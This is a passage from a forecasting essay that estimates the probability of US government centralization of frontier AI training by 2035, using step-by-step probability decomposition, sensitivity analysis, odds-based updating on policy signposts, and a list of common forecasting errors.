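or less than three weeks. If the project held only a third of the American chips, the gain would still be less than two months, compared with six months from pooling two equal American developers. The count leaves out South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states, and it doesn't measure talent. But an allied developer would need to bring exceptional people or methods to be worth a long negotiation.

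Level D is much less likely than level B, because a project that reached level B would probably stop there. A president who had centralized American developers would also need a foreign government's consent and have to accept more foreign staff on a secret project. Allies could provide money, electricity and chipmaking machines without giving up a developer, so even a close partnership might stop short of level D. A war or a shared fear of China could overcome these obstacles, as the war against Germany did in the 1940s. A US project that reached level B would have perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of also reaching level D by the end of 2035.

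## Combining the factors into a probability and updating it

Nobody seems to have published a probability for level B, in which one authority commands the frontier training of at least two leading developers. A forecaster can estimate one by splitting the event into steps and estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Four steps are enough to forecast whether the United States will reach level B by the end of 2035.

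- Recognition: the country's leaders come to see a threat or an opportunity in frontier AI that present arrangements can't handle.
- Preference: having seen it, they choose to command training instead of using lighter measures, such as inspections or licenses.
- Feasibility: having chosen command, they find the legal power, money and political support to take command of at least one frontier developer by the deadline.
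- Pooling: having taken command of one, they also bring another leading developer under the same authority by the deadline.

Suppose the chances are 60, 35, 70 and 55 percent. Then

P(B) = 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.7 × 0.55 = about 8 percent.

The inputs are illustrative judgments, and a careful reader could choose others from the same evidence. Multiplying the inputs for recognition, preference and feasibility gives a probability of about 15 percent for level A, government command of one developer.

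### Fitting the inputs to the evidence

With nine years to go, 70 percent seems a fairer probability for recognition than 60 percent. Wiblin thinks that two events in 2026, the July hacks and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, did the most to build support in Congress for action. Officials see an opportunity as well as a danger. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The probability shouldn't be much higher than 70 percent, because the decisive advance could happen inside a company and alarm nobody in Washington until it is too late to matter.

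The estimate for preference should come down, because the government has repeatedly chosen milder measures. It responded to the July hacks with an accord and a task force, and to its worries about Fable 5 with an export order that it lifted after 18 days. Hindustan Times reports that officials expect the Super Intelligence Force to leave risk management mainly to companies and to look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Clayton may even let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

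Another reason to lower this estimate is that a higher figure for recognition includes milder alarms, and leaders are more likely to respond to those with mild measures. A figure of 30 percent allows for this, but it shouldn't be much lower because the country will hold two presidential elections before the deadline.

Feasibility can stay at 70 percent. The legal obstacles are serious if developers resist, but contracts would avoid most of them, and the developers' resistance may be weakening. Axios reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company that already slows itself down might accept officials who slow down its competitors too. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to have the power to block a training run, which is a much smaller power than ordering the run and taking the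 model.

Workshop participants gave a consortium 14 of the 34 points they assigned to government-led projects, so 41 percent is a starting point for the probability of pooling. The estimate should be higher because the leading companies are so close in capability that if the government commanded only one, others would still have nearly the same model. A project that began with one company in 2030 would also have five years to add another.

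*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* records another reason from one participant: OpenAI has promised to "merge and assist", meaning it would stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and help it instead. Two other participants doubted that the present administration wanted to coordinate a large public-private effort. A figure of 55 percent is reasonable, but little more than a guess.

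The revised inputs give

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.55 = about 8 percent,

the same as before, because the higher chance of recognition and the lower chance of preference cancel out.

### Which input matters most

The estimate is the product of four inputs, so raising any one of them by 10% raises the estimate by 10%. The input with the largest ratio between its high and low plausible values therefore affects the estimate most. The last column of the table shows how the estimate changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the other three stay at their central values.

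| Input | Low | Center | High | Estimate for level B as this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5% to 9% |
| Preference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% to 13% |
| Feasibility | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 6% to 10% |
| Pooling | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 6% to 10% |
| All four together | 2% | 8% | 24% | |

Preference affects the estimate most, because its high value is two and a half times its low one. Even a large change in the legal outlook moves the estimate by only a few points. A forecaster would therefore gain more from studying how officials choose between commanding an industry and regulating it than from reading more about the Defense Production Act.

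The extreme results, 2 and 24 percent, occur only if all four inputs are wrong in the same direction. That would be very unlikely if they were wrong for unrelated reasons, but a war over Taiwan could raise all four inputs at once. The range is therefore a rough guide to what reasonable people might believe, not a 90 percent interval.

### Why the workshop's figure is higher

The workshop's participants gave a consortium a 14 percent chance, nearly twice the estimate here. They were answering a different question.

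The workshop participants had to assume that an American developer builds AIR-10 by the end of 2035, but the 8 percent estimate is not conditional on that. They could also count any two laboratories as a consortium, and two participants cited this broad definition as a reason to rate a consortium as likely. A rough conversion given with the workshop's results used invented figures to adjust for both differences, which lowered 14 percent to about 7.

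Unlike the first two, the third difference raises the probability of level B, because level B also includes takeovers that happen after AIR-10 or without it. If 7 percent is right for the workshop's route, an estimate of 8 percent leaves only 1 percentage point for all the other routes, which is probably too little. If the other routes together were as likely as the workshop's, the total would be about 14 percent.

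Past AI projects also point upward. The government led 23 percent of them, and using that figure for level A gives

0.23 × 0.55 = about 13 percent.

On the other hand, the workshop took place in 2025, before the government had responded to several alarms in a row with light measures and before private spending on data centers reached its present level. These events justify an estimate below 13 or 14 percent, though it is hard to say how far below. Someone who trusted both methods equally would settle on about 11 percent. The 8 percent is a defensible working figure, but it is more likely too low than too high.

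Neither number is precise. The workshop's organizers found only two studies showing that methods like theirs can be accurate over such long periods, and they suspect that the true uncertainty is wider than their participants' intervals. The two participants with the lowest forecasts for any government-led project ended the day with intervals of 0 to 35 percent and 1 to 40 percent for the probability that a perfectly informed forecaster would give.

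### Rough figures for levels C and D

Level C adds a ban on other private frontier training. A government that had centralized two developers because it thought their models too dangerous for private hands would have the same reason to stop everyone else. It could also recruit the researchers whose work it had banned, a route to a government laboratory that one workshop participant described. But a ban would need a new law or a chip monopoly that survived in court, and a government that mainly wanted a better model than China's could leave the remaining companies alone. If the chance of C given B is 40 percent, then

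P(C) = 0.08 × 0.4 = about 3 percent.

Level D adds a foreign developer. The obstacles abroad suggested a chance of 10 to 20 percent given B, and the middle of that range gives

P(D) = 0.08 × 0.15 = about 1 percent.

The chance of at least one of C and D is between 3 and 4 percent. An error in the estimate for B changes the estimates for C and D in proportion, so if B were really 16 percent, C and D would double as well.

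### Updating with odds

New evidence should change the estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if centralization is coming than if it isn't. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 8 percent is odds of 8 to 92.

The rule is to multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing the evidence if centralization is coming by 2035, divided by the chance of seeing it if centralization isn't. Suppose a forecaster names a signpost for the coming year and gives it a 30 percent chance in the first case and 10 percent in the second. The ratio is 3. If the signpost appears, the odds become

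3 × 8 to 92 = 24 to 92,

and the probability is 24 / (24 + 92) = about 21 percent.

If the year ends without the signpost, the ratio is 70 / 90, or 0.78, and the estimate falls only to about 6 percent. The asymmetry is normal, because the signpost was unlikely to appear in either case. The two possible results must also balance. The signpost has an overall chance of 11.6 percent, and

0.116 × 20.7 + 0.884 × 6.3 = 8 percent.

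A forecaster whose possible new estimates average 12 percent should already have moved to 12.

The estimate should also fall as years pass without centralization. If the risk were the same every year, three such years would lower the estimate for 2035 from 8 percent to a little over 5 percent, simply because less time would remain. But the risk probably isn't constant, since a new president takes office in January 2029 and AI may become much more powerful before then, so the estimate should fall slowly at first.

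Several signposts can come from one decision, and multiplying their separate ratios then overstates the evidence. Suppose the president directs chips to a government training run, Congress funds the run a month later, and each event alone would have a ratio of 3. After the chip order, Congress is likely to fund the run whether or not the project ever takes in more than one company. If the funding's ratio given the chip order is only 1.2, the two events together raise the estimate from 8 to 24 percent. Multiplying the two ratios of 3 would raise it to 44 percent.

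The four steps can be used to check any large update. Suppose a foreign state steals a frontier model and serious harm follows. Raising only recognition (to 0.95) and preference (to 0.5) gives an estimate of 18 percent. But the same shock would probably also reduce political obstacles and make officials want every leading developer in the same secure project. Feasibility might then rise to 0.8 and pooling to 0.65, which gives 25 percent, close to the 26 percent that a likelihood ratio of 4 would give. If the two methods had instead produced 18 and 60 percent, one of the inputs or the ratio would need to be rechecked.

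### Signposts to watch

The likelihood ratios in the table are judgments. Each row starts again from 8 percent, so the results can't be added together.

| Date | Signpost | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | Congress funds a frontier training program under government command | 3 | 21% |
| December 11, 2026 | Congress passes another stopgap spending law | 1 | 8% |
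| January 31, 2027 | The accord's signatories have met all their deadlines | 0.9 | 7% |
| February 1 to 12, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force recommends that officials control training runs | 2 | 15% |
| February 1 to 12, 2027 | The Force endorses an industry body that regulates its own members | 0.7 | 6% |
| November 7, 2028 | The winning presidential candidate has promised government control of frontier training | 2 | 15% |
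| No date set | The president uses the DPA to direct computing power to a government training run | 5 | 30% |
| No date set | A court lets the government compel a developer's main training run | 6 | 34% |
| No date set | Two leading developers agree to give one agency their top models | 8 | 41% |
| No date set | Congress requires a federal license for large training runs | 1.2 | 9% |
| No date set | China puts its leading laboratories' training under one authority | 3 | 21% |
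| No date set | A foreign state steals a frontier model and serious harm follows | 4 | 26% |
| No date set | The government answers a disaster by halting frontier training everywhere | 0.5 | 4% |

The December deadline is the nearest. By late October the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The annual defense bill deserves more attention. Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row, and AI was among the issues still open this year. The Senate never brought its version to the floor, so negotiators will probably settle the text informally. A forecaster would have to read the final text to see whether it gives the president power over AI training.

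If the companies meet the accord's deadlines, that will be weak evidence, because they will probably do so in any case. Channel NewsAsia reports that they are supposed to announce by December 31 how they will check that their models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Missing the deadlines would be stronger evidence, because it would embarrass the officials who chose persuasion over rules.

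The Force's report could matter more. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". If the report proposed letting officials decide when training runs start, that would be a real change of direction. The report may be late, because the charter allows an extension past 120 days, but a delay should barely change the estimate. The charter also allows the Force's work to pass to a permanent agency, which should raise the estimate slightly because a national project needs an authority with its own staff.

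The ratio of 5 for use of the DPA applies only when the government directs computing power to training that it commands. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the law as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. On October 22, for example, Trump invoked it for oil production, refining and pipelines, which opened the way to federal financing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. That order was not generally seen as a step toward a state oil company, and a similar order that helped to finance chip factories would have a ratio close to 1.

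Court rulings are easy to misread. Anthropic's challenge to the D.C. Circuit's decision is still pending, with no public date for a ruling. If the decision stands, the Pentagon can still punish American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. National Law Review describes this as a possible expansion of a law that agencies had mostly used against hostile or compromised companies. Even so, the law would only give the Pentagon the power to refuse a product.

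A presidential order requiring a developer to train a model would raise the estimate, because it would be strong evidence that the president wants a national project. If a court struck down the order, the estimate would fall part of the way back but stay above 8 percent.

A licensing law could raise or lower the estimate. It would give officials the staff, the information and part of the authority that a project needs, but it would also let them deal with many dangers without starting one. The same applies to "kill switches", for which Wiblin sees signs of very broad support in Congress.

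Essays for and against nationalization are very weak evidence about whether centralization will happen. Ackerman called for nationalization in October and the R Street Institute argued against government control in June, but people would have written both pieces even if centralization were never going to happen.

### Common errors

Not all state involvement is centralization, but the two are easy to confuse because the government is involved in so much. On November 5, for example, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits and protect American AI against misuse, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* notes that the attorney general said American innovators would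 continue to power development.

In June, Trump said of shares in AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That partnership concerned profits. A forecaster who treats profit-sharing as centralization will raise their estimate after every such announcement and, within a year or two, conclude that centralization has already happened. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by asking who can start the next training run and who will own a usable copy of the model.

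A mistake that is harder to notice is multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a severe crisis is 30 percent.

| | In a crisis (30%) | Without one (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders prefer command | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Command is feasible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| They pool several developers | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
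| Product | 38% | 2% | |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 8 percent. The correct answer weights the two products by their chances:

0.3 × 38 + 0.7 × 2 = about 13 percent.

The averages are too low because the conditions that favor centralization tend to occur together. A forecaster is making this error if they can state an input without saying what has already happened in the scenario. For example, anyone who puts feasibility at 62 percent should be able to describe the president who has just decided to take command and explain that decision.

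A forecaster who raises the estimates for both recognition and preference because of China may be counting one reason twice. Fear of China should raise the preference estimate only if it makes leaders choose command over other ways to compete, such as chip controls.

Relying on one analogy produces confident estimates that change greatly when the analogy does. A forecaster who thinks only of the Manhattan Project may start from the 78 percent rate for megaprojects, which is more than three times the rate for past AI systems. A quick test is to redo the estimate using electricity or the wartime railroads as the analogy. If the result moves from 60 to 5 percent, the first estimate depended almost entirely on the choice of analogy.

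Many forecasts also stop when a company finishes the decisive model, but a government can still take command of the next training runs at several companies after that, which would be level B. Aschenbrenner's critics, for example, could argue, perhaps correctly, that Washington is too slow to organize a project before AI research speeds up, but that wouldn't rule out level B afterward.

If feasibility meant being in time for the first AIR-10, its probability might be 35 percent instead of 70, and the estimate would fall to 4 percent. The mistake is easy to spot because the forecast gives no probability for the years between the breakthrough and the deadline. The workshop left those years out on purpose, and *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* suggests that later research consider a government that acquires AIR-10 without having developed it, and one that misses AIR-10 but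 builds the first superintelligence.

Checking the arithmetic catches some of the remaining errors. For ten of the 11 workshop participants, the probabilities for the five forms of project added up to within one percentage point of their overall forecast, but one participant's total was off by eight points. Anyone estimating levels A to D should also check that they haven't rated any level more likely than one it requires.
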